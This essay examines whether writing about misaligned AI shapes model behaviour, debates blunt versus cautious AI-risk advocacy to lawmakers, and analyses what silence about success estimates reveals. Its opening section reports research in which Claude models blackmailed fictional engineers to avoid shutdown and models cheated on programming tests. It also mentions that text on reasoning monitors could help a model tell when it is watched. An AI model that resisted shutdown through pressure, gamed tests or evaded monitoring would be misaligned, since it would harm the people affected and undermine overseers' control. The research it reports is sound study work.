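| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. The documents about misaligned AI therefore only moved a model from slightly better than chance to about chance, and only in situations they covered. The documents about aligned AI had a much larger effect. Filtering also helped, which is the experiment's best evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so warnings may not have caused the harm.

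The researchers then gave all four models the same assistant training. When they also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one that had read about aligned AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one that had read ordinary text. The model that had read extra documents about misaligned AI did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it is easier to train a model out of behaviour it already recognizes. But when the researchers added such documents only near the end of the first stage of training, some of the harm lasted. The researchers couldn't afford to train each model more than once, and a multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of what a model would do if it could act.

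OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a follow-up in March 2026 with a more capable model, similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI, another on 230,000 about misaligned AI and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about subjects such as mathematics and programming, but gave them no safety training.

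On multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller. In tests of ordinary conversation, both copies given the extra documents behaved at least as well as the third, and neither was consistently better than the other. On tasks, including programming problems that the copies could pass only by cheating, they did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI called these results early and said that more documents, or documents of another kind, might have had a larger effect.

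Anthropic's researchers found a bigger effect from good examples. In an earlier test, Claude models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers who planned to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to expectations the models formed in the first stage of training, most likely from science fiction. Claude misbehaved more in such tests when the AI in the story had a different name, which supports this explanation. When the researchers trained a model on stories about admirable AI and documents about the principles they wanted Claude to follow, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

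They did this by adding good examples and did not test removing the bad ones, so their experiment shows that good stories can help, but not that warnings caused the blackmail. Other training can also remove the behavior. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineers in up to 96% of runs, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in the same test.

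Even if nobody wrote about dangerous AI, models could learn bad behaviour from stories about people. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human helpers. In 100 of the stories, the helper responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. A model trained only on harmless stories gave such advice to rude users less than 1% of the time.

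In related experiments, the model copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones. A story about a kind assistant who turns on people might therefore do more harm than one about an obviously evil machine. But the researchers used a small, concentrated set of stories on a model that had already finished its main training. A single essay among billions of web pages would have far less influence.

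### Whether to publish anyway

Some readers told the AI Futures Project that it shouldn't have described an AI takeover in *AI 2027* because doing so might help cause one. The project's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argued that anything it wrote would make very little difference, since AI models already learn from thousands of stories about good and bad AI, and that developers' later training usually removes the effect.

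In the first experiment, Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens, or fragments of words, about misaligned AI, roughly as much text as 375,000 essays of 10,000 words each. This raised the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points in some situations and not at all in others, so one more essay would make no measurable difference.

Pessimistic writing about AI might, taken together, affect how AI behaves, but alignment organizations produce only part of it, and the novels and films would remain if they stopped publishing. AI developers can do far more with little effort. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of training on examples of AI behaving well by adding them in the last 1% of the first stage of training. One researcher who had urged AI companies to investigate the problem later added a notice to his essay, asking people to change how they train AI, not what they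 say to each other.

The worry about training data is also a particularly bad reason to hide a success estimate, because "We give our program a 10% chance" doesn't describe any behaviour that a model could copy. A detailed story about an AI deceiving its developers does describe such behaviour, and a description of how developers monitor a model's reasoning might help the model work out when they are watching. Tice and colleagues think developers may still need to filter out such descriptions. The people who write them could still publish them, with a standard label that developers' filters can detect.

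## Keeping political access

Harrow's policy director has twenty minutes with a senator. She thinks AI companies should stop trying to build AGI, because there is a serious chance it will kill everyone. She has also brought a modest bill that would make the companies report their safety tests, and the senator might sponsor it. If she brings up extinction, he may decide she is a crank and lose interest in the bill. So she doesn't mention extinction, her greatest worry, and talks instead about the bill and about terrorists using AI to design weapons, which also worries her.

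Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, wrote that too many people had described this approach to them, including members of the AI safety community, investors and politicians. They present the reasoning fairly, though their aim is to attack it. Each step depends on a claim about politics that could be false.

| Step | What has to be true | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
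| It would be best if AGI development stopped, but governments won't stop it | No amount of persuasion would win a halt in time | Few people have asked for one, or an accident may change opinion |
| The advocate should therefore work for a weaker policy that could pass | The weaker policy would reduce the danger and wouldn't make a halt harder to win later | Legislators may think they have dealt with the problem |
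| If she makes extreme claims or demands, people will take her less seriously on the weaker policy | Listeners judge her by the most extreme thing she says | They may respect frankness, or already share the worry |
| She should therefore say only what helps the weaker policy, without saying anything false | Her silence won't mislead or alienate the people she needs | They may notice that her remedy doesn't fit her stated worry, or find out later what she left out |

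The director could tell the senator that AI might kill everyone or that the government should stop AGI, and the third step covers both. The first is a belief and the second is a demand, and he might accept one and reject the other.

How much a loss of credibility matters also depends on how good the weaker policy is. Suppose the reporting bill has a 30% chance of passing if the director keeps quiet about a halt, and a 20% chance if she says everything. She should speak up if

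gain in the chance of a halt × value of a halt > 10% × value of the bill

If she thinks a halt would do 50 times as much good as the bill, speaking up is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a halt by more than 0.2 percentage points. If she thinks a halt would do only 1.25 times as much good, speaking up has to raise the chance by more than 8 points. Two advocates can agree about how senators react and still disagree about what to tell them, because one expects the bill to do more good than the other does.

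### Years of work behind the scenes

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, made the best case for the cautious approach by pointing to what quiet work had achieved, including the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, companies' responsible scaling policies and export controls on advanced chips. He thought most such progress came from dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view, rather than from attention-grabbing public statements. These people need to keep their access to officials. An official drafting a rule on chip exports wants someone who understands chips, but may stop inviting her if her views on the end of the world become an embarrassment.

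But Muehlhauser wrote that those who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should argue for that view "loudly and repeatedly", because the greatest obstacle was a lack of political will. He thought public argument might be necessary but would never be enough. He also noted that, years earlier, writing about AI risk had influenced many of the people working behind the scenes.

People can also work behind the scenes without being reticent. Someone can spend five years on export controls, never give an interview, and tell every official she meets that she is doing it because AI might kill everyone. Muehlhauser's list is good evidence that patience and expertise work. But it can't show that the same people would have achieved less by being frank about their reasons, so it doesn't support reticence.

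### Leahy and Alfour's attack

Besides calling the approach dishonest, Leahy and Alfour argued that it doesn't work, because cautious speakers create the obstacle they complain about. They told anyone who felt trapped by the Overton window that "YOU ARE the Overton window". Suppose a senator hears one person call for a halt and asks twenty other experts what they think. If ten of them privately agree but talk only about safety tests, the senator will conclude that the first person is on the fringe. Leahy and Alfour said people had often told them they were a minority voice, citing the AI safety community's support for responsible scaling policies as evidence.

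If they are right, experts risk less by being candid when more of them speak. The first expert to call for a halt might lose half her invitations, while the twentieth might lose none. Each then has a reason to wait for the others, even if all twenty would be better off speaking together. Leahy and Alfour wanted Open Philanthropy and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, to go first with a joint press release saying that AGI progress should stop. Safety staff at AI companies would then repeat the message, and company leaders who agreed would follow. Leahy and Alfour admitted that people who spoke honestly would lose influence in the short term.

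They accused Christiano of the "loudest silence". He replied that he had never hidden his views about AI's dangers or the advantages of going more slowly. He often said that the risk would be lower if developers could coordinate to build AI later, but he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, and that he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who said he was friendly with many of the people under attack, objected that "pause" could mean several things. If companies stop training larger models while factories keep making chips, the chips pile up, and developers can advance rapidly when the pause ends. He thought a sufficient pause would look more like asking Nvidia and TSMC, which design and make the chips, to mostly shut down. He also thought that good scaling policies, if a regulator enforced them, could reduce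 the risk to less than 5%, partly by stopping development where necessary. Someone who believes this has much less reason to risk losing the weaker policy by calling for a halt, since the two are nearly as good.

Greenblatt still agreed with part of the essay. He thought organizations should state their views on AI risk clearly and might be able to push the Overton window a long way. He called it "sketchy" to avoid saying true things in order to stay respectable and gain power.

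Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that he would press a magic button to stop all AGI progress for 50 years. But he didn't think others should have to call for a pause, because he doubted that a generic pause would be good government policy. He compared the problem to climate change. Scientists helped by saying publicly that it was a real danger, but in his view, pressuring them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt the cause. He therefore wanted people to state such beliefs plainly without all having to make the same demand.

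Another commenter said that Leahy and Alfour owed much of their audience to the people they were criticizing, because the heads of leading AI companies had publicly acknowledged the risk. If other companies had been ahead, the commenter argued, their leaders might have dismissed the risk as science fiction. Someone else answered that powerful AI systems would have alarmed eminent scientists no matter who built them.

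Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano at ARC, objected to the accusation of bad faith and asked whether the essay's writers were connected to ControlAI. That campaign had sent a truck around London's Parliament Square playing a video of Christiano giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover and a 50% chance of doom overall. ControlAI was anonymous at the time, which was awkward because its allies were demanding candour, but its website soon named a Conjecture employee as its director. The video also weakened the complaint that Christiano was hiding his fears, because it showed him stating them on camera.

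The replies show that Leahy and Alfour were too quick to treat a policy disagreement as a lie, but the practice they described does exist. Eli Tyre, who had interviewed people in policy jobs while evaluating grants, thought many of them said true things about AI-designed weapons but left out other beliefs that would damage their credibility.

Another commenter recalled that just before the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, a senior figure in AI policy said the letter was stupid and would make future policy work much harder. The recollection is useful because it contains a prediction that could be tested, and within three months somebody was in Washington finding out how congressional offices would react.

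### Soares's case for speaking bluntly

By 2025 MIRI had turned to public campaigning. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argued that people in AI policy were being far too timid. He described a dinner in late 2024 at which he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. The boldest thing any of them said was that future AI might help Iran build nuclear weapons. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI might start improving itself, become superintelligent and wipe everyone out, and that this could begin in as little as three years.

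Soares thought the guests had wasted their chance, and that voicing milder worries can also do harm. It may confuse a politician who is trying to understand the subject, or turn a potential ally into an opponent if he fears superintelligence but dislikes petty regulation. It also makes people suspicious, because someone who expected everyone to die would probably ask for more than an annual report. An advocate who returns a year later to say that everyone may die has to explain why she didn't mention it before.

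He also suggested that many people assume a statement would be badly received because they would be embarrassed to make it. They never make it, so they never find out whether they were right. Some try it once while signalling that they know it sounds mad, and their listeners then treat it as mad. Soares used "courage" to mean naming the real problem plainly, which a speaker can do politely. She might tell a senator what she believes, add that he doesn't have to agree, and offer to work with him wherever their interests overlap.

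Soares's main evidence was the reaction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Before publication, they asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. The response surprised Soares, and would surprise anyone who expected such people to laugh at the title.

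The sample is still very small. Soares didn't pick the seven at random, and even if he had, five out of seven would be consistent with a true rate of strong praise anywhere from about 29% to 96%. Endorsing a book also doesn't commit anyone to a policy. Soares himself reported that few of the celebrities he wrote to without an introduction answered, and that most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, although some officials praised the book privately.

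The officials' reaction is the most relevant, and it supports both sides. If they privately admired the book, an advocate could safely have talked to them about extinction. But they also thought that agreeing in public would hurt them in some way, and politicians who think that may be reluctant to be seen with the advocate.

One critic in the comments had often been annoyed when people treated contentious claims as obvious, and thought listeners relax if a speaker acknowledges that she is saying something strange. The critic also thought the Overton window had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had already been receptive in the summer of 2023, and that blunt advocates were responsible for much of the shift since then.

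Another critic, who put the risk nearer 25% than 90%, said he couldn't honestly tell people that "this is ridiculous and should stop". He worried that a blunt demand might succeed in the wrong form, and gave the example of Iranian leftists who said the same about the Shah and got a revolution they hadn't wanted.

Someone who had spent a year at PauseAI supported Soares. This campaigner had hoped that people who joined over other issues would eventually care about extinction, as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But when PauseAI got its material shared in "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group of 80,000 people, nobody responded. Its campaigns about copyright did little better. One organization's failures don't prove much, especially as the artists may have wanted payment rather than a pause, but they show that a milder message is not automatically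 more popular.

### SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares had advised friends among the drafters to say much more explicitly that AI threatened to cause extinction, and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. He said the bill instead more or less required companies to file annual safety reports.

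One of the drafters took the veto as proof that Soares's advice was wrong, reasoning that the bill had been only slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have become law. Soares thought the bill's mildness had been the problem. He quoted Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put America behind China, and JD Vance, who said it would protect established companies from new competitors. Both sounded as if they were discussing rules for an ordinary industry, and Soares concluded that the message about extinction had not reached them.

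He acknowledged that the veto fits both theories, so it does little to settle which is right. Suppose the drafter's theory gave the bill a 50% chance of failing and Soares's gave it 60%. Someone who began by thinking the two theories equally likely should, after the veto, give Soares's about a 55% chance. Newsom's explanation doesn't favour either theory. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored whether people were using them for anything risky.

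Soares's critic asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against SB 1047 surely wouldn't have. The critic thought they had probably persuaded Newsom to veto it. Soares had no firm view on whether a blunter bill would have passed. He remembered saying at the time that it would be less likely to pass but would do more for the debate, though he warned that hindsight might have biased his memory in his favor.

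This makes the disagreement narrower than it appears. The drafters wanted a law, while Soares wanted politicians to start discussing extinction, which even a defeated bill could help with. He thought SB 1047 had hindered that discussion by implying that annual reports would be nearly enough. His critic thought the bill, though far from sufficient, would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover.

The remarks by Cruz and Vance are also only weak evidence that a blunter message would have worked. After Vance had read *AI 2027*, an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Soares was encouraged that Vance was now discussing the real problem, but Vance still had much the same objection after reading the blunt version.

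### What happened when people briefed lawmakers

ControlAI, the campaign behind the truck, has since tested speaking bluntly on a much larger scale. García Martínez described the results in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Between September 2024 and February 2026, she gave 140 introductory briefings in the United Kingdom, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff. Of these briefings, 42% were for members of the House of Commons, 35% for the House of Lords and 22% for the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

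She asked them to support a short public statement whose first sentence mentions "the risk of extinction from AI". When she showed a draft to several staff and members of Parliament, they all told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But by February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had signed the statement.

The statement is cautious, though. It cites calls by Nobel laureates, scientists and the heads of AI companies for action on extinction risk, so the signatories don't have to say that they expect extinction themselves. They then ask the government for binding regulation that it had already promised, not for a halt. ControlAI raised a ban on superintelligence later, once parliamentarians knew the subject better. So although the signatures don't show that a hundred parliamentarians would have signed a call for a ban, they do show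 that an advocate can mention extinction and still win support for an achievable policy, contrary to the cautious argument.

The campaign's growth also fits Leahy and Alfour's claim that the first people to speak out lose the most. García Martínez found the first ten supporters the hardest to get, because each saw a risk in going first. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing her to colleagues.

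*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports 125 signatories by May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the lawmakers who weren't already supporters signed after meeting ControlAI. That rate leaves out everyone who ignored the invitation. If 1,000 lawmakers received an email, 160 accepted a meeting and 78 of those signed, the campaign would have persuaded nearly half of the people it met but fewer than 8% of the people it approached. Lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more curious about AI than those who don't.

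The comparison with other British campaigns is encouraging but hard to interpret. ControlAI gained about 94 signatures a year, while Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained about 45. Friends of the Earth took three and a half years to win 412 signatures for a climate law, but the law passed. ControlAI had helped prompt two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment.

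ControlAI also mostly met people without government jobs. Over about the same period, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The cautious argument is mainly about access to ministers and senior officials, who write the rules. ControlAI's record can't show whether blunt speech reduced that access, because ministers would probably have met large companies far more often than a small nonprofit anyway.

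None of this evidence comes from neutral observers. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* claims briefings with over 200 parliamentarians "without mincing words", but ControlAI compiled the figures itself. lgonza and the co-author disclosed that they belong to a group founded by some of ControlAI's staff. ControlAI also names Connor Leahy as its US director. He argued in 2023 that candour would work, and he now helps run the campaign that reports candour has worked.

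The American evidence is older and more tentative. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held with congressional staff in May and June 2023, while he was working at the Center for AI Safety. He had expected people to laugh at the idea of extinction risk. Most had no strong opinion, many were grateful for someone who could explain AI, and some said they were already worried. He warned that staff are supposed to be kind to visitors and would not have told him if they thought he was an idiot.

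Akash thought that about four of the staffers cared a lot about extinction and could help pass legislation. Many others were sincerely glad that someone was working on the problem but did not intend to work on it themselves. A commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* who had tried similar work in Washington in 2018 was more sceptical. He said offices hire many staff for their skill at pretending to listen, and he doubted that the Overton window was as wide as Akash thought.

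The meetings also tested candour only partly, because Akash listed loss of control and superintelligence among other dangers and rarely emphasized them. He later wished he had said more about them. He was surprised by how much the AI safety community in Washington discouraged people from being direct, although he thought some of its members really would lose influence if they said everything. Before the trip, one fairly prominent person in AI policy had told him not to go.

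During Akash's trip, the Center for AI Safety published the statement that ControlAI would later quote, in which leading scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Akash had helped draft it and hadn't expected much from it. Once it was published, he could cite it in meetings instead of asking staff to take a stranger's word about extinction. This is the best support for Leahy and Alfour's idea of speaking together, because a single sentence signed by prominent people made the subject easier for everyone to raise afterwards.

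Neither ControlAI nor Akash compared a blunt briefing with a cautious one. An organization could do so by randomly choosing which lawmakers hear about extinction first and which hear about terrorism or fraud. If 48% signed after the blunt briefing and 38% after the cautious one, the organization would need about 380 lawmakers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting signatures would also miss the harm that cautious advocates fear most, which is that officials quietly stop inviting them.

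### How funders can shape speech

A funder can change what organizations say without asking them to. Suppose one foundation provides 70% of Harrow's budget. Another of its grantees calls for a halt to AGI and loses its grant a few months later. The foundation may have had a good, unrelated reason, but Harrow's director doesn't know whether it did. She has thirty salaries to pay, so she takes the word "extinction" out of her next speech.

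Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, claimed that Open Philanthropy had this effect on work about long-term risks. He said its grantees had to seem unlikely to become a public-relations risk or say anything weird or controversial. In his account, Open Philanthropy would never state this condition, because doing so would look bad, but grantees who didn't follow it would gradually lose their funding. He mainly blamed the need to protect the reputation of Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation, Good Ventures, supplied most of the money. Habryka was confident of the broad pattern but warned that he was speculating about something hard to observe. He said his own organization was among those that could no longer get funding.

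Another participant, who was much more comfortable with political tact, said Open Philanthropy had tried to block or restrain several attempts to explain AI risk plainly to policymakers. He expected Open Philanthropy to answer that the messengers were inexperienced and might do harm. He thought this concern had sometimes been right, and that Open Philanthropy had become less restrictive over time.

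Muehlhauser disputed much of this. He said Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its own harsh critics, and he shared examples of its staff and grantees criticizing leading AI companies. He corrected the list when it turned out that a few examples came from journalists Open Philanthropy hadn't funded. He confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. But he said Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such projects to other donors, and that it was short of promising proposals rather than money.

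His examples answer part of the charge by showing that someone could criticize an AI company and still have a grant. But Habryka's claim was narrower. He thought it was safe to mix praise and criticism, but not to tell Anthropic to stop. Examples also can't show how many people censored themselves, since someone who decides not to speak out leaves no record. On the other hand, an organization that loses a grant because its work is poor will find it more comforting to believe it lost the grant for speaking out. Funders could remove some of the guesswork by publishing what they won't support. In this exchange, Good Ventures' reluctance to fund right-of-centre work became clear only after people asked about it.

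Money can also encourage people to speak bluntly, or at least to report that blunt speech works. The comparison of ControlAI with other campaigns ends by recommending that donors give more to ControlAI.

### What changed in 2026

At a 2025 hearing, members of a House committee talked openly about AGI and its dangers, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. One of them, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe". But most of Congress had said much less. In January 2026, *What Washington Says About AGI* reported on a search by Claude for every member's public statements about AI. Claude found no substantial quotes from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Awareness of AGI was not widespread and did not follow party lines, although views on existential risk were partisan at the extremes.

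That month, the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence. By September, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that Bernie Sanders, whose briefing for senators followed Coxon's resignation, was planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly. Senator Josh Hawley had sent OpenAI 16 questions about its agents' attack on Hugging Face and called the company's conduct "reckless".

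This shows that politicians don't always stop listening to someone who raises extinction. It is weaker evidence against the claim that governments won't stop AGI. A senator can plan a bill that has no chance of passing, and Hawley was asking about an attack that had already happened, which any legislator can do without believing that AI might kill everyone.

Blunt advocates can't take all the credit for the change either. AI agents had broken into a real company, and that would have worried legislators even if nobody had briefed them. Soares's critic could count the break-in as more evidence that AI's growing abilities move the Overton window. The change also doesn't show that candour would have worked in 2023. Soares's friend made the same point about the book endorsements.

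For Harrow's director, though, the choice is easier than it used to be. She can tell the senator that she thinks AGI might kill everyone, that she would stop its development if she could, and that she would like his help with a reporting bill in the meantime. He may still think a halt is impossible, but this is much less likely to be the first he has heard of the danger.

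## What silence tells an outside reader

A donor opens Harrow's annual report and finds no success estimate in it. She can ask how likely Harrow would have been to leave it out if the program were going well, and how likely if it were going badly. Bayes' rule combines her answers with what she believed before she opened the report.

### The same silence under different rules

Suppose she started with a 30% probability that the program was going well. Bayes' rule is

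P(going well | silent) = P(silent | going well) × P(going well) ÷ P(silent)

where P(silent) is the total chance of silence, however the program is going.

Under a blanket rule with rare exceptions, Harrow might be silent 90% of the time when the program is going well and 95% of the time when it is going badly. The chance that the program is going well and Harrow is silent is 30% × 90%, or 27%. The chance that it is going badly and Harrow is silent is 70% × 95%, or 66.5%. Harrow's silence therefore lowers the donor's probability that the program is going well only slightly, from 30% to 27 out of 93.5, or about 29%.

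Now suppose the director chooses case by case, and stays silent 20% of the time when the program is going well and 80% of the time when it is going badly. The donor starts with a 30% probability that the program is going well. The probability that it is going well and the director stays silent is 30% × 20%, or 6%, and the probability that it is going badly and the director stays silent is 70% × 80%, or 56%. When the director stays silent, the donor's probability that the program is going well therefore falls from 30% to 6 out of 62, or about 10%.

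In the second case, silence counts against Harrow only because publication would have counted in its favour. If the selective director had published an estimate, the donor's probability would have risen to 63%. Anyone who treats an organization's silence as a bad sign must therefore treat publication as a good one.

A second silent year lowers the donor's estimate only from 29% to 28% under the blanket rule, but from 10% to below 3% if the director chooses afresh each year.

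The donor often won't know which rule Harrow follows. If she thinks the two rules are equally likely, silence should leave her at about 21%. It should also raise her probability that Harrow has a blanket rule from 50% to about 60%, because organizations with such a rule are silent more often. Harrow can help her by announcing its rule before it has anything to hide, because a director who adopts a blanket rule the week after she sees a bad estimate is still withholding selectively.

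### Why bad news should come out

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that selective silence can fail completely. They wrote about sellers who know the quality of their goods, but the argument also applies to Harrow. Suppose donors know that Harrow has a success estimate, and that every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Harrow wants donors to believe its chances are as high as possible. It can prove its estimate at no cost, perhaps by showing its internal records, which it can't fake.

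If organizations like Harrow always stayed silent, donors would assume an estimate of 50, the average. But a director with an estimate of 70 would then do better to publish it, and so would anyone else above 50. Donors would realize that the silent organizations were all below 50 and assume 25. Everyone between 25 and 50 would then want to publish, which would bring the assumption down to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only an organization with an estimate of 0 had no reason to publish. Even a director with an estimate of 10 would publish it, because donors would otherwise assume a lower one.

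Alignment organizations rarely publish success estimates, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong for them. Economists have studied two ways the argument can fail.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops partway if publishing is costly. Harrow's staff might have to spend weeks defending the figure, or a newspaper might quote it without its caveats. Suppose this is as bad for Harrow as a drop of 20 points in what donors believe. Let t be the estimate at which the director doesn't mind whether she publishes. If she publishes, she ends up with t − 20. If she stays silent, donors know only that her estimate is somewhere between 0 and t, so they assume t/2. Setting the two equal gives

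t − 20 = t/2, so t = 40

A director with an estimate of 50 publishes, because she loses 20 points by publishing and the remaining 30 is still better than the 20 donors would assume if she kept quiet. With an estimate of 30 she would be left with only 10, so she keeps quiet. A donor who hears nothing should assume 20, since 0 would be too harsh and 50 too generous. The cutoff for publishing is always twice the loss, so once the loss reaches 50 points nobody publishes, and donors learn nothing from silence.

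Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that doubt about whether the information exists has a similar effect. Imagine 200 research institutes. A hundred of them have never worked out an estimate and can't prove that they haven't. The other hundred have estimates spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing is free. If those with estimates below t stay silent, there are t of them, and their average is t/2. Donors have nothing to go on for the hundred without an estimate, so they assume 50 for each. The average over all the silent institutes is what donors will believe about any one of them, and at the cutoff it must equal t:

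(100 × 50 + t × t/2) ÷ (100 + t) = t

This simplifies to t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, which gives a cutoff of about 41. Of the 141 silent institutes, 100 have no estimate and 41 are hiding one. A donor who accuses a silent institute of hiding an estimate would be wrong about 71% of the time, but the institutes with no estimate make it much easier for the others to hide theirs. If donors become 90% sure that any given institute has an estimate, the cutoff falls to 24. Publishing some answers from a staff survey, as Conjecture did, makes it harder for an organization's leaders to suggest later that nobody there has a view.

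Both obstacles can apply together, and then most estimates stay hidden:

| Situation | Who stays silent | What a donor should assume about a silent organization |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing is free and donors know there is an estimate | Only those at 0 | 0 |
| Publishing costs 20 points | Those below 40 | 20 |
| Donors see a 50% chance that there is an estimate | Those below 41, and those without one | 41 |
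| Both | Those below 63, and those without one | 43 |

### Whether readers are sceptical enough

These calculations assume that donors draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game. Some players, the senders, had private information and could share or withhold it. The others, the receivers, had to act on what they were told or on the sender's silence. Senders shared favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But some bad news stayed hidden, because many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" when a sender withheld information.

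The senders seem to have understood this. When Jin and colleagues asked them to predict what receivers would do, their predictions were right on average. How much they withheld was strongly related to those predictions.

A few trusting donors are enough to make silence worthwhile. Suppose publishing is free and everyone knows Harrow has an estimate, but one donor in five ignores the silence and still assumes 50. If the director cares about the average opinion of her donors, she will hide any estimate below 17. If half the donors are that trusting, she will hide anything below 33.

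The receivers made this mistake only when they played without repeated feedback, and people who fund alignment research get very little feedback. A donor who gives to Harrow in December may never find out what estimate the director withheld, so she can't learn from experience how much to infer from the director's silence. But people playing a game for small sums may think less carefully than someone deciding where to send a large part of her savings, and at least one such donor thought very carefully about MIRI's silence.

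### Which way silence points

Alignment organizations differ in how they want to appear, unlike sellers, who always want their goods to look better than they are. A research institute that needs donors and engineers gains from seeming likely to succeed. A campaign to halt AI development gains from seeming alarmed, because its case depends on AI being dangerous. A company that sells AI may prefer to give a moderate p(doom), because a high one would make its business look reckless and a very low one would make its safety team look naive.

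Suppose an organization's p(doom) is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Half of such organizations want to look alarmed and half want to look calm, but outsiders can't tell which are which. Publishing takes no effort, and everyone knows that each organization has a figure. If outsiders assume 50 percent when they hear nothing, organizations that want to look alarmed will publish only figures above 50, and those that want to look calm will publish only figures below 50. The undisclosed figures then average 25 percent in the first group and 75 percent in the second, or 50 percent overall, so the outsiders' assumption is correct. Silence therefore doesn't shift their average estimate in either direction, and the silent organizations have no reason to start publishing.

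An outsider can infer more from silence if she knows what the organization wants people to believe. She should suspect that a silent campaign group is less worried than it says publicly, and that a silent company is more worried. MIRI in 2018 is a harder case, because it wanted people to be worried about AI in general but hopeful about its own research. Withholding a p(doom) could therefore suggest that it was less worried than it seemed, while withholding an estimate of its research's chances of success could suggest that it was more worried.

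Estimates of this kind are also hard to verify. A director whose private estimate is 10% can publish 40%, and nobody can expose the difference by checking her records. The economists' models assume that published figures are always true, so donors only have to interpret silence. In practice, donors also have to judge whether the published figures are honest.

Silence about research results can even be good news. Under a policy of hiding whatever might speed up AI, a successful team has more to hide than a failing one. Suppose Harrow would be silent 95% of the time if its work were going well and 80% if it were going badly. Silence would then raise the donor's probability that the work is going well from 30% to about 34%. The best-known case of someone reading silence this way comes from nuclear physics.

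### The missing fission papers

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin at the end of 1938, and within about a year physicists had published around a hundred papers on it. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried to persuade colleagues to withhold their results, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. In 1940 Gregory Breit had more success with a voluntary scheme in the United States. Journal editors sent him and a committee of physicists any papers that touched on uranium, and authors agreed to hold back the sensitive ones, some until after the war.

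In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway describes how the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov interpreted this silence. Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. Early in 1942, while serving in the Soviet air force near Voronezh, Flyorov went to the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no responses and almost nothing about fission. The leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing on it. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and that spring he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to do the same.

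Most of the library scene comes from Flyorov's later recollections, though his letters from the time also argue from the absence of papers. His influence is less certain, because Soviet agents in Britain had already reported plans for a bomb in 1941, and the government might have started its own project that autumn without him.

Flyorov's inference was good because he knew what the journals had looked like before. Suppose he began with a 10% probability of a secret American project. If there was one, the papers had, say, a 90% chance of disappearing. If there wasn't, they might still disappear because physicists had gone to work on radar or the war had delayed the mail, but the chance of that was only, say, 5%. Seeing the papers disappear should then raise his probability of a secret project to about two thirds.

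He couldn't learn from the empty journals how to build a bomb, how much uranium it needed, or how to purify the uranium. But he learned that physicists who knew more than he did had results and thought the subject was worth hiding, which was valuable information for a government deciding where to spend scarce money in wartime.

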